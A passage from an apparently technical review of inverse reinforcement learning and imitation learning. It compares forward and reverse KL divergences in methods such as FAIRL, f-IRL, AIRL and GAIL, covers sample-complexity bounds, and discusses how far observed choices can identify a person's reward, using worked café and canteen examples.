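Ghasemipour and colleagues asked why adversarial methods copy behaviour so much better than cloning does when demonstrations are few. They had two hypotheses. One was that adversarial methods also match the states a demonstrator visits, while cloning matches only her choices in those states. The other was that reverse KL suits imitation better than the forward KL that cloning minimises. They meant FAIRL to separate these hypotheses, since it minimises forward KL, as cloning does, but also matches states.

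They used four simulated robots: a half-cheetah, an ant, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. For each robot, they trained a demonstrator on a known reward and recorded 4, 16 or 32 of its trajectories, keeping one step in 20. They ran every method with three random seeds. The scores below are for the ant, measured by the known reward, with each policy taking its most likely actions.

| Demonstrations | 4 | 16 | 32 |
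|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 82 | 258 | 147 |
| Reverse KL | 6,024 | 5,811 | 5,984 |
| FAIRL | 6,607 | 6,267 | 6,365 |

The reverse-KL row is labelled AIRL in the paper, but the method used an ordinary classifier and so returned no reward. FAIRL did better than reverse KL on the ant and the walker, and the two were close on the half-cheetah and the hopper. When the policies sampled their actions instead of taking the most likely one, FAIRL had the higher average in all twelve combinations of robot and number of demonstrations.

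Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute the advantage over behavioural cloning to state matching. They don't conclude that either forward or reverse KL is better, and say that either method can beat the other with enough tuning. FAIRL, the forward KL method, needed reward scales of 64 to 256, compared with 2 to 16 for reverse KL, and was more sensitive to its settings on the ant task.

Their conclusion about state matching is plausible because, by the chain rule, matching state-action pairs means minimising what cloning minimises plus a penalty for being in the wrong states. They also test DAgger, an older method in which the demonstrator shows what to do in the states the learner reaches. It scored 6,978 on the ant, so dealing with unfamiliar states was enough for a good result. Still, FAIRL and reverse KL could practise in the simulator and cloning couldn't, so comparing them with cloning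 doesn't completely isolate the effect of state matching.

The experiment is a weak test of direction. Each robot had one demonstrator, a single trained policy, and Ghasemipour and colleagues say that a proper test needs demonstrators with several distinct ways of acting. FAIRL's score also pushes the policy the wrong way near a match. FAIRL may still have trained well because Ghasemipour and colleagues limited the classifier's outputs, penalised steep changes in them, and kept whichever version of the policy scored best on the known reward during training. That last step would hide a policy that came close to the demonstrator and then drifted away, so FAIRL's good results are not clear evidence for forward KL. Ke and colleagues' bandit and grid are much smaller but cleaner tests of direction, because they have several modes and exact solutions.

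### Rewards inferred under three divergences

Ni and colleagues ran a closer comparison, because f-IRL learns a reward and they could change the divergence while keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. They used the same four kinds of robot, with 1, 4 or 16 demonstrations and three seeds. The figures for the ant are each method's score as a fraction of the demonstrator's.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 16 |
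|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, forward KL | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| f-IRL, reverse KL | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| f-IRL, Jensen-Shannon | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| f-MAX, reverse KL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With one demonstration, the forward-KL runs averaged 4,860 with a standard deviation of 303, and the reverse-KL runs averaged 3,707 with a standard deviation of 2,278. The runs varied too much to establish that forward KL is better, since with three seeds, one failed run could account for the whole gap. On the other three robots, the three versions of f-IRL never differed by more than 0.05.

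The zeros for AIRL conflict with Fu and colleagues' results, where AIRL reached about 80 per cent of the demonstrator's score on the ant task with 50 demonstrations. Ni and colleagues reimplemented it with a different reinforcement learning method and report that it failed even after extensive tuning. A result that depends this much on the implementation is little evidence of which divergence AIRL minimises.

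They also compared the inferred rewards in an experiment where a point starts in the corner of a square room and the target is to spend equal time everywhere. Forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and maximum entropy IRL all gave similar rewards, which rose with distance from the starting corner. This makes sense because it takes a larger reward to draw the point to distant places. The classifiers from GAIL and f-MAX showed a different pattern that would not have produced uniform visits.

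In another room, the target was a single bell-shaped cluster around the centre. Ni and colleagues report that minimising forward KL gave a mode-covering reward and minimising reverse KL gave a mode-seeking one, although both methods brought both KL divergences close to zero. If both rewards reproduce nearly the same state frequencies, they differ mostly in ways that barely affect the fit. A cluster with one peak is also a poor test of mode-seeking, because there is no second mode to leave out.

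### Using the reward again

A reward that explains behaviour should reproduce it when a new policy trains on it from scratch. Ni and colleagues tried this with rewards inferred from one demonstration:

| | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The figures are again fractions of the demonstrator's score. Both methods returned rewards that work without the policy trained alongside them. But the f-IRL row averages over all three divergences, so it can't show whether one of them gave a better reward. Maximum entropy IRL, which compares trajectories, did about as well as f-IRL, which compares states.

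In a harder test, Fu and colleagues inferred a reward from a healthy ant running forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on the same reward. The damaged ant had to turn to face forwards and crawl. A policy that GAIL copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8, and the trajectory version of AIRL scored barely higher. AIRL with a state-only reward scored 130.3. In another of their tasks, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall had moved since the demonstrations, and only AIRL with a state-only reward reached it consistently.

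Ni and colleagues repeated the ant test and report these scores:

| Reward used to train the damaged ant | Score |
|---|---|
| AIRL (Fu and colleagues' figure) | 130.3 |
| f-IRL | 141.1 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 145.5 |
| True reward (Fu and colleagues' figure) | 315.5 |

The ant learned to move forwards with each of the three inferred rewards, but scored less than half of what it did with the true reward. The differences between the three are small, and the comparison mixes results from two laboratories and two training methods. Ni and colleagues couldn't reproduce the AIRL figure, and they don't state which divergence f-IRL used. Their table also lists −29.9 for GAIL, which is the score for the maze in Fu and colleagues' paper. An appendix reports 232.5 for f-IRL, but that is its best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, and the other methods' scores are unchanged.

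Despite these doubts, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) repeats the claim that AIRL's reward transfers better than GAIL's, citing Fu and colleagues. The ant and maze results from Fu and colleagues support that claim when the reward depends only on states. They don't show that the advantage comes from the divergence, because AIRL's classifier also has a different structure from GAIL's, and AIRL failed in the altered maze when its reward was not restricted to states.

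## How do the divergences behave when demonstrations are few?

The examples so far have treated a record of choices as if it gave the person's true probabilities. A short record can differ greatly from those probabilities, and what is missing from it affects the two directions of KL differently.

Suppose a woman eats lunch at one of three cafés, which are next door to her office, one street away and two streets away. Each extra street lowers her reward by 1.36, so under the exponential rule her true probabilities are 75.6, 19.4 and 5 per cent. An observer watches ten independent lunches. The chance that she never goes to the far café is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and it falls below 5 per cent only after 59 lunches. Say the observer sees eight lunches next door and two at the middle café.

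Minimising forward KL requires only those ten lunches, and a café she didn't visit has no weight in the fit. If the reward is θ × streets, the best fit matches her average distance of 0.2 streets, which gives θ = −1.72. This overstates her dislike of walking, but the model still gives the far café a probability of 2.6 per cent because it extends the trend from the other two cafés.

Reverse KL also depends on her probability of going to the far café, which is zero in the record. Reverse KL to the raw record is therefore infinite for every θ and can't be used to rank one reward above another.

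Forward KL works here only because the reward class is narrow. If each café has its own reward, the likelihood keeps rising as the far café's reward falls, so no finite value maximises it. The system would then infer unlimited aversion to the far café from its absence in the demonstrations, even though that absence had a 60 per cent chance of happening anyway.

### Filling the gap

An analyst can smooth the record by adding a small amount to each count. The table shows the inferred θ for the same ten lunches. The true value is −1.36.

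| Added to each count | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| 0.5 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| 0.01 | −1.71 | −2.07 |
| 0.0001 | −1.72 | −2.49 |
| 0 | −1.72 | no finite fit |

As the addition shrinks, forward KL settles and reverse KL keeps falling. Adding 0.5 works well for this woman, but it would be too generous for someone who would never walk that far. With a separate reward for each café, both directions give the logarithms of the smoothed frequencies. The far café's reward is then 2.2, 2.8 or 6.7 units below that of the one next door, depending on whether the analyst added 1, 0.5 or 0.01. The analyst's choice therefore determines how much the woman is assumed to dislike a café she hasn't yet visited.

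An adversarial method's discriminator fills the gap less visibly. Ke and colleagues estimate an f-divergence from samples through a lower bound,

D_f ≥ max over φ of [ person's average of φ(x) − model's average of f\*(φ(x)) ],

where φ is an adjustable score and f\* is a function derived from f (its convex conjugate). With u as the person's probability divided by the model's, the best score is 1 + log u for forward KL and −1/u for reverse KL. At the far café the record gives u = 0. For forward KL, lowering φ there brings that café's contribution to zero and no further. For reverse KL the contribution is model(x) × (1 + log(−φ)), which grows without limit as φ falls. So a fully flexible estimator gives the same infinite answer as the raw record, and the estimate is finite only if something restricts φ.

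The system's inference then depends on how the classifier is restricted. If the classifier's log-odds can change only by a fixed amount per street, training stops when the policy's average distance matches hers, at θ = −1.72. This is the forward-KL answer, even if the policy trains on the reverse-KL score. If the classifier has a separate output for each café, it learns that lunches at the far café are never hers, and θ keeps falling.

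Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, describe the resulting trade-off. A simpler class of discriminators reduces the error from a finite sample, but a richer class is needed to guarantee that the policy gets nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. They also note that the Jensen-Shannon divergence may fail to generalise from samples. For example, if steering angles are recorded to many decimal places, no recorded angle recurs exactly in the model's output, so a flexible enough classifier can memorise the recorded angles and separate the two sets perfectly. The estimated divergence is then log 2, its maximum, even if the model steers exactly as the person does. Limiting the classifier avoids this, but the system then no longer minimises the divergence it is named after.

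### How quickly the fit improves

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how the error shrinks as n, the number of independent trajectories, grows. They assume that the system knows the dynamics and that the reward is a weighted sum of d bounded features. Each candidate reward predicts a soft-optimal policy, which maximises the total of reward and an entropy bonus of known size. The system chooses the weights that minimise the gap between the best achievable total and the total for the recorded behaviour.

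The objective that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse is feature matching, so it differs from maximum likelihood only when the record is finite and outcomes are random. In that case the likelihood can also become hard to optimise. In one small example, the negative log-likelihood of a single trajectory is 1.29 at one setting of the weights, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them, so a search that starts from the second setting may have to accept higher values before it reaches lower ones. The feature-matching objective is always convex, so it avoids this problem.

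Their main result is that the excess forward KL between trajectories falls in proportion to 1/n. "Excess" means the amount above what the best reward in the class would achieve. If some reward fits exactly and outcomes are deterministic, classical statistics gives its average for large n as

d / (2n).

A model with 22 features, like the one in the taxi study, would then have an expected divergence of 0.11 after 100 trips and 0.011 after 1,000, however many turns each trip involves. The new theorem gives a bound of the same order that holds with high probability at finite n. Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank only as 1/√n, so halving them took four times as many trips instead of twice as many.

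The theorem also covers the squared Hellinger distance,

Σ ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )²,

which lies between 0 and 2 and never exceeds KL. It suits short records because it can't be infinite. Suppose each café has its own reward and the fitted model never goes to the far one. The forward KL from the woman's true probabilities to this model is infinite, although the model is wrong about only one lunch in 20. The squared Hellinger distance is 0.051.

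Once n is large enough, forward KL, reverse KL and squared Hellinger distance agree up to constant factors when they compare the estimated model with the best-fitting one, so sampling error looks much the same whichever divergence is used to measure it. The choice of fitting loss still matters, because the theorem's estimator minimises forward KL and the agreement holds only between two models from the same class. When no reward fits the person exactly, as with the woman and her two daughters, minimising forward KL and minimising reverse KL can lead to different rewards however long the record is.

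The bounds hold even if the person doesn't visit every state. They also allow for misspecification, in which case the estimate approaches the best-fitting reward. But every change in the weights must have some effect on behaviour, and the smaller the weakest effect, the more trajectories are needed before the theorem applies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in deterministic worlds where some reward fits, no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. They ran no experiments, and say that empirical work is needed to see how the theory carries over to practical problems.

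### Longer tasks

Longer tasks give a copied policy more chances to go wrong. Suppose it has a 0.001 chance of making a mistake at each step and earns nothing from then on. It loses 4.9 steps' worth of reward on average in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved that this quadratic growth can be unavoidable. With S states, H steps and N trajectories, cloning loses reward of order SH²/N in the worst case. Without further assumptions, no other method does better, even one that can ask the demonstrator what to do as it goes along. The loss comes from states missing from the data, where the learner doesn't know what the demonstrator would do or where each action leads.

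If the learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator never varies her choices, the loss falls to the smaller of H√(S/N) and SH^1.5/N. The method that achieves this loss copies her actions in states where it has seen them, and elsewhere it picks actions that bring its state frequencies close to hers. With 100 states (S), 100 steps (H) and 10,000 trajectories (N), and ignoring constants, the formulas give a loss of 100 for cloning, the entire available reward, and 10 for the method that knows the dynamics.

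Xu and colleagues compare cloning with occupancy matching when rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. If the average forward KL per choice is ε, the bound on cloning's loss is proportional to √ε/(1 − γ)². If an f-divergence between the occupancies is ε, the bound on occupancy matching's loss is proportional to √ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, √ε is multiplied by 10,000 in the first bound and by 100 in the second. But the two values of ε measure different things. A divergence between occupancies already includes the error in which states the policy visits, so it is harder to make small. Xu and colleagues say their result doesn't show that GAIL is better overall.

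Part of cloning's bad record comes from how researchers measured its error. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse it as maximum likelihood over whole trajectories. If the candidate policies number K and one of them is the demonstrator's, then with probability 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance between her trajectories and the copy's is at most

2 log(K/δ) / n.

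The length of the task doesn't appear. If the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation, the lost reward is at most four times this distance multiplied by the largest possible total reward. When each step can earn up to one unit, that total is H, the number of steps, so the limit on the loss grows linearly with the length of the task.

The result is compatible with the quadratic lower bound because K can grow with H. A policy with a separate rule for every step has so many possible versions that log K grows in proportion to H, which brings back the quadratic growth. A policy that uses the same rule throughout avoids this. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss relative to the available reward didn't grow with the length of the task. IRL with a short list of features should benefit in the same way, since it uses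 the same few weights to explain every choice.

But people vary their choices, as the soft-optimal rule assumes. Foster and colleagues show that for such demonstrators, the lost reward in general falls only as 1/√n. When every step can earn reward, the number of trajectories needed may again grow with the square of their length.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that cloning can also match the 1/n rate of IRL when d features are enough to describe the person's choice probabilities directly. They conclude that IRL is preferable when a few features describe what she wants but her policy is complicated, and cloning when the reverse holds.

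### Good predictions from a wrong reward

A system can predict behaviour well, or earn nearly as much as the person, while its estimate of her reward is badly wrong. The theorem on fast rates does bound the error in the reward weights, but it counts each error according to its effect on behaviour. For a single choice with σ = 1, the weighting is the covariance of the features under the model's choices. Take a feature that marks one particular action, which she chooses with probability p. An error of Δ in that action's reward then counts as

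p(1 − p) Δ².

This product is about 1/n on average, so a typical error in the reward is 1/√(n p(1 − p)). The table gives this error after 1,000 choices.

| Probability of the action | Typical error in its reward | Expected forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.0005 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.0005 |

The predictions are equally good in every row, but the reward error is five times larger in the last row than in the first.

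The contrast can be extreme for rarer actions. Suppose a driver goes through a red light at an empty junction one time in 1,000, and the model puts the probability at one in 10,000. The forward KL is only 0.0014. Her choices imply that going through is worth 6.9 units less than waiting, while the model's probability implies 9.2 units less. Now suppose an emergency makes going through worth 8 units more. Her true reward implies that she goes through 75 per cent of the time, but the model predicts 23 per cent, so an error that barely affected predictions of ordinary driving now makes the model wrong about which action is more likely.

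*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a bound with the same weakness. The method first estimates the person's policy, then calculates the reward from its log-probabilities. An error in the policy, measured by the square root of its forward KL, can be multiplied by up to √(2/p) in the reward, where p is a lower limit on the probability of every action. That factor is 2 when p is one half and 141 when p is one in 10,000. The paper suggests keeping estimated probabilities away from zero, which stabilises the calculation but works like smoothing. For any driver who runs the red light less than 1 per cent of the time, a floor of 1 per cent would make the inferred reward for running it 4.6 units lower than the reward for waiting.

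The paper's experiments compare its new method, GenPQR, with an older one, DeepPQR, in a simulated task where both are given the reward for one action and must estimate the rest. Both start from the same estimated policy, so no divergence between the person's behaviour and that policy could show which method's reward was closer to the truth. With 200 trajectories in which the action with the known reward was fairly rare, the mean squared error in the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories in which that action was more common, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60.

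## Can any divergence single out the person's reward?

A divergence compares one set of behaviour with another, so a reward affects it only through the behaviour that the reward produces. If two rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, every divergence gives them the same score, in either direction, whether it is measured over trajectories, state-action pairs or states. A longer record doesn't help, because it only describes the same behaviour more precisely. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the simple example of someone who moves from A to B, who may like B or may dislike A.

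For a single choice under the exponential rule, the only ambiguity is a constant added to every reward. In a sequence of choices the ambiguity is larger, because a person may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the rewards it leads to later, and we can infer only their total from her behaviour.

### All the rewards behind one policy

For soft-optimal choosers, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards produce a given policy. Suppose that the entropy bonus has weight σ, that each later reward counts γ times as much as the one before it, and that the policy gives every action some probability. Then the rewards are

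r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(next state) ],

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward, for which v turns out to be the value function, and no other reward produces the policy. A count of unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state.

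Economists had the result earlier, and Kang credits it to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar on hidden-shock models. If a person always takes the best action, the set of possible rewards is even larger. Cao and colleagues note that her choices then fit any reward that is positive for the action she takes in each state and zero for every other action.

Suppose the café customer who stays where she is nine times in ten is choosing between a café at the top of a hill and one at the bottom, with σ = 1 and γ = 0.8. Setting v to zero in both cafés gives the first column below. Setting it to 5 at the top and 0 at the bottom gives the second.

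| | Routine reward | Hill reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the top | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| Walk down | −2.30 | 2.70 |
| Stay at the bottom | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Climb up | −2.30 | −6.30 |

Under the routine reward, she dislikes moving and doesn't care which café she is in. Under the hill reward, she prefers the top café, enjoys walking down and hates the climb. She stays at the top to avoid ending up at the bottom, and at the bottom to avoid the climb. Both rewards imply that, in either café, she stays exactly 90 per cent of the time, so no divergence can distinguish between them.

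### When the ambiguity matters

An assistant that only has to choose between plans can use either reward, as long as the world stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all the rewards in the set agree on how much better one policy is than another, provided that the dynamics and the discount γ don't change. For example, starting from the top café, always staying earns 10.99 units more than always moving under both the routine reward and the hill reward.

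Now suppose that whenever she walks down, a new free minibus takes her back to the top before her next choice. Walking down no longer affects where she will be next, so only the immediate rewards matter. The routine reward still implies that she stays at the top 90 per cent of the time. The hill reward implies that she walks down 86 per cent of the time, because she can now have the walk without the climb. The test that used a reward inferred from a healthy simulated ant to guide a damaged one involved the same kind of change.

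The hill reward is a potential-shaped version of the routine reward. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that one can add

Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)

to any reward without changing the optimal policy, for any function Φ, where s′ is the state the person actually reaches. They showed that this holds in every world. The formula of Cao and colleagues contains an average over next states instead, and that average depends on the old dynamics. In the old world the two versions are equivalent, but they can come apart when the world changes.

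With the minibus, the prediction depends on how the system stores the hill reward. If it stores the reward as a table of states and actions, walking down keeps its reward of 2.70 after the bus arrives. If it stores the routine reward plus a shaping term for the state the customer actually reaches, walking down and ending up back at the top gives a reward of −2.30 + 5 − 4 = −1.30. Staying gives 0.89, which is 2.20 higher, so the system again predicts that she stays 90 per cent of the time. Shaping by the state actually reached therefore still works when the dynamics change, while shaping with the old transitions built in does not. Neither version works when the discount changes. On the customer's last day in town there is no future to weigh, and both versions of the hill reward imply that she walks down 86 per cent of the time.

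Surviving in this sense means only that the shaped reward still agrees with the unshaped one. If she actually enjoys the walk down, the 90 per cent prediction is wrong, and no one could have learned that from the old record.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Assuming that the person cares only about which state she is in, not what she does there, shrinks the set of rewards that fit her choices. A shaping term then has to be the same for every action in a state, or the shaped reward would depend on actions. Kang shows that behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected value at the next step is the same for every action.

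Fu and colleagues used a condition that is easier to check, called decomposability, to argue that AIRL can recover a state-only reward. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if all the states are linked. *f-IRL* uses the same condition and proof.

This works in a deterministic world. If one action leads to x and another to y from the same state, a shaping function must have the same value at x and y. Chains of such pairs connect all the states, so the function has the same value everywhere. Kang's version of the proof also requires that every state can be reached in one step from some state, and that the algorithm has converged exactly.

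*f-IRL* calls the condition mild and reports that all the environments in its experiments can satisfy it. Kang replies that deterministic systems with little branching routinely fail it, and the commuter's Saturdays are an example. Her two possible first stops, the library and the pool, are linked, and so are her two possible second stops, the bakery and the fishmonger, but no state leads to both the library and the bakery. Every Saturday includes one first stop and one second stop, so adding ten units of reward to both the library and the pool does not change her choices. Those choices can show whether she prefers the library to the pool, but not whether she prefers the library to the bakery.

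When outcomes are random, decomposability isn't enough to identify a person's reward. Suppose the woman with two daughters lives at 0, between the western town at −1 and the eastern town at 1, and the railway now sells only two tickets, which she can buy wherever she is. One takes her home, and the other takes her to the eastern or western town with equal chance. She can reach all three places from any of them in one step, so the dynamics are decomposable. But her average position is zero with either ticket, so adding any multiple of position to her reward leaves her choices unchanged. Her choices show how she values home relative to the average of the two towns, but not which town she prefers. If the railway later sells a direct ticket east, we can't use the inferred reward to predict whether she would buy it.

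The theorem in *f-IRL* doesn't require deterministic dynamics, so the lucky dip is a counterexample to it as worded. Kang's general criticism is that some non-constant function can have the same average under two actions even when they lead to different distributions over next states. *f-IRL* also repeats a theorem that any reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on states. Shaping by actual arrivals is an exception, since it also depends on the next state.

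Another problem with assuming a state-only reward is that there may be none that fits the choices. If being at the top were valuable enough to make the café customer stay there nine times in ten, it would also make her leave the bottom nine times in ten. Since she stays in both, no state-only reward fits, and the direction of the divergence matters again. Over a long record, forward KL gives the two cafés equal rewards. Reverse KL makes one café worth 5.3 units more than the other, and which one depends on where the search starts. So although the state-only assumption would make the reward unique if it were true, the inferred reward can depend on the divergence when the assumption is false.

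### Fixing the free numbers by assumption

Economists usually keep rewards that depend on actions and fix the free numbers by assuming the reward of one action, the anchor, in each state. They then work out the other rewards. In John Rust's model of a bus company's maintenance decisions, for instance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its reward comes from the cost of a new engine. Once the analyst knows r for one action in every state, the formula of Cao and colleagues becomes an equation for v with a single solution.

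A natural anchor for the café customer is to set the value of staying put to zero in both cafés. Leaving is then worth −2.20 in both, which is the routine reward plus a constant.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. That is right within one world, but using the reward to predict behaviour in another makes the anchor a claim about her preferences. If the hill reward is the true one, staying at the top is worth one unit more than staying at the bottom, and setting the anchor to zero in both cafés leaves out that difference. With γ = 0.8, one unit per visit adds up to a difference of five in value. After the minibus arrives, the anchored reward predicts that she stays at the top 90 per cent of the time, but she stays only 14 per cent of the time. A difference of 0.55 units per visit would be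 enough to make walking down the more likely choice.

It is better to measure the anchor where possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lets the analyst fix the average reward in each state over any chosen mix of actions, instead of the reward of one action. Separate records can supply this number if they show the average outcome for people who choose as the person does. The paper suggests this for medical decisions, with historical outcomes under standard care as the reference.

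A penalty on large rewards also picks out one member of the set. Of the rewards that fit the café customer's choices, the one with the smallest sum of squares is 1.10 for staying and −1.10 for leaving, in both cafés. It makes the same predictions as the routine reward. The penalty selects it only because its numbers are smaller, which isn't evidence that she is indifferent between the cafés.

Shehab and colleagues list the rules by which earlier methods choose a reward. Some methods choose the reward that makes the person's behaviour beat the next-best alternative by the widest margin. Maximum entropy IRL, they say, selects the reward that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. But every reward in the set gives the demonstrations the same likelihood, so any further selection has to come from the restricted reward class or a penalty on its weights.

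Cao and colleagues suggest that maximum entropy IRL implicitly assumes the person is short-sighted, which would amount to choosing a constant v. This is true of a system that takes the person's log-probabilities as rewards, but not of the model for whole routes. When the commuter's three routes were equally good, that model made the river road twice as likely as the bridge, whereas a short-sighted chooser would have split her trips evenly between the two.

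### Watching her in a second world

Further evidence can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose an observer records the café customer before and after the minibus starts running. Before, the log-odds of staying at the top are log 9, or 2.20. If the hill reward is true, they fall to −1.80 afterwards. The difference of 4.00 comes entirely from the future value she used to lose by walking down. Dividing it by 0.8 gives 5, the value of being at the top compared with the bottom, and the formula then yields every reward up to one overall constant. If she still stays 90 per cent of the time, the difference is zero and the routine reward is correct.

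Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two records that share one reward but differ in dynamics or in discount. If the two settings differ enough, either no reward explains both records or exactly one does, up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same situation with several people who share a reward. When only their discounts differ, identifying the reward requires dynamics under which no function of the state except a constant has the same expected next value for every action. Identifying a state-only reward from a single person places the same requirement on the dynamics.

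Not every pair of settings is informative. If the observer sees the customer only with the minibus running and on her last day in town, her choice doesn't affect her future in either case. The observer can therefore learn only the immediate gap between staying and moving, not how much she likes the top café itself. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general test for such failures. If shaping the original reward with one potential in the first world and another in the second can give the same new reward in both, the observer can't distinguish the new reward from the original, even with both records.

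Even when choices in two worlds would identify the reward in principle, the worlds may be too similar for this to work in practice. If the minibus came only one time in 100, the customer would stay at the top 89.7 per cent of the time under the hill reward, instead of 90. An observer would need around 45,000 of her choices there before the difference was twice its standard error. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward when the equations are nearly redundant.

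A task with a known end can serve the same purpose as several different worlds, because only the immediate reward counts on the last choice, while the future also counts on earlier ones. Cao and colleagues show that this variation is often sufficient to single out the person's reward, if the reward stays the same throughout and the analyst knows what the final state is worth. In the two-café world, a task with two choices would be sufficient, given enough repetitions.

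That approach fails if her reward may change over time, because every step then has its own free numbers. Shehab and colleagues deal with this case by choosing the sequence of rewards with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end and extends each period for as long as a single reward can explain the choices in it. They prove that it always finds the minimum number of changes and runs in polynomial time. They also consider choosing the rewards that need the fewest features, which is harder and requires an approximation. Both rules are reasonable if her tastes are stable or simple, but the choices alone don't show that they are.

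### The penalty assumed in her objective

The entropy bonus is also an assumption, and replacing it with a different penalty changes the inferred reward even with an exact fit and an unlimited record of choices. The penalty in the person's assumed objective is therefore the only divergence that affects the reward inferred from a perfect fit.

Suppose a canteen serves seven dishes, one of which is fish. Somebody who picked at random would have fish one time in seven. A woman has it four times in seven and divides her other lunches evenly among the remaining six dishes. Assume that she maximises her expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the random default:

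Σ π(a) r(a) − Σ default(a) f(u(a)), where u(a) = π(a) / default(a).

The penalty is an f-divergence with weight 1. At the best policy, a small shift from one dish to another gains exactly as much reward as it adds in penalty, so

r(a) = f′(u(a)) + constant.

She chooses fish at 4 times the default rate and each other dish at half the default rate. With KL(person || default), f′ is log u plus a constant, so fish's reward advantage over any other dish is log 4 − log ½ = log 8, or 2.08. Since the default is uniform, this is the ordinary entropy bonus and exponential rule. With KL(default || person), f′ is −1/u, and the advantage is −0.25 + 2 = 1.75. With half the chi-squared divergence, where f(u) = ½(u − 1)², f′ is u − 1, and the advantage is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5.

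| Assumed penalty | Advantage of fish | Share of fish after a price rise worth 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| KL with the person first | 2.08 | 15% |
| KL with the default first | 1.75 | 12% |
| Half chi-squared | 3.50 | 33% |

Fish ranks first under all three penalties. The same ranking holds for any smooth and strictly convex f, because f′ rises with u, so the options always rank by how far she exceeds the default. The strength of the preference does change, and is twice as large under the chi-squared penalty as under KL with the default first.

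The ranking depends on the default. If she had fish only twice in seven lunches, minimising KL with the person first would still put fish 0.88 units ahead of the other dishes, because she has it twice as often as random choice would give. But an analyst who treated the menu as two options, fish and everything else, with an even split as the default, would put fish 0.92 units behind.

An assistant that only has to order her favourite dish needs to know only how she ranks the dishes. The strength of her preference matters if getting fish has a drawback. If she has to queue for it and queueing lowers her reward by 3 units, an assistant that assumes the chi-squared penalty should order fish, but one that assumes either KL penalty should not. Strength also matters for gambles and for any decision that weighs her preference against somebody else's.

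There is some independent reason to assume KL with the person first. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake, and point instead to a model by Matejka and McKay in which a person pays for information about her options before she chooses. Entropy measures the cost of that information, and her choices follow the exponential rule. The model covers only a single choice, and extending it to sequences would mean tracking how her beliefs change as she learns.

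The analyst can't tell from the lunches alone which of the three penalties is right, because each fits them perfectly with its own reward. The person's response to the price rise can distinguish them if the analyst knows how much the rise costs her. If her share of fish fell to a third, that would support the chi-squared penalty, and a fall to 15 per cent would support the exponential rule. Telling 15 per cent from 12 would take many more lunches.

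## What is inferred when people do not choose as the model assumes?

A wrong choice rule, like a wrong penalty for the canteen customer, often reproduces the behaviour exactly with the wrong reward, and every divergence is then zero. In other cases, no reward makes the wrong rule fit, and the choice of divergence determines which wrong reward the system infers.

### The nearest wrong model

Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL whether or not the model is right. If no θ reproduces people's choices, the estimate therefore converges to the θ with the smallest forward KL as more choices are recorded. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) state this result for models with a single best θ and cite a 1982 paper by the econometrician Halbert White for the exact conditions. In a review of White's book on the subject, the statistician Cosma Shalizi mentions that even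 this convergence fails under some kinds of misspecification.

More data therefore brings the estimate closer to the nearest model in the class, which may still describe the person poorly. "Nearest" means having the lowest forward KL divergence only because the system maximised likelihood. A system that minimises another divergence will approach a different model, which is occasionally a better one.

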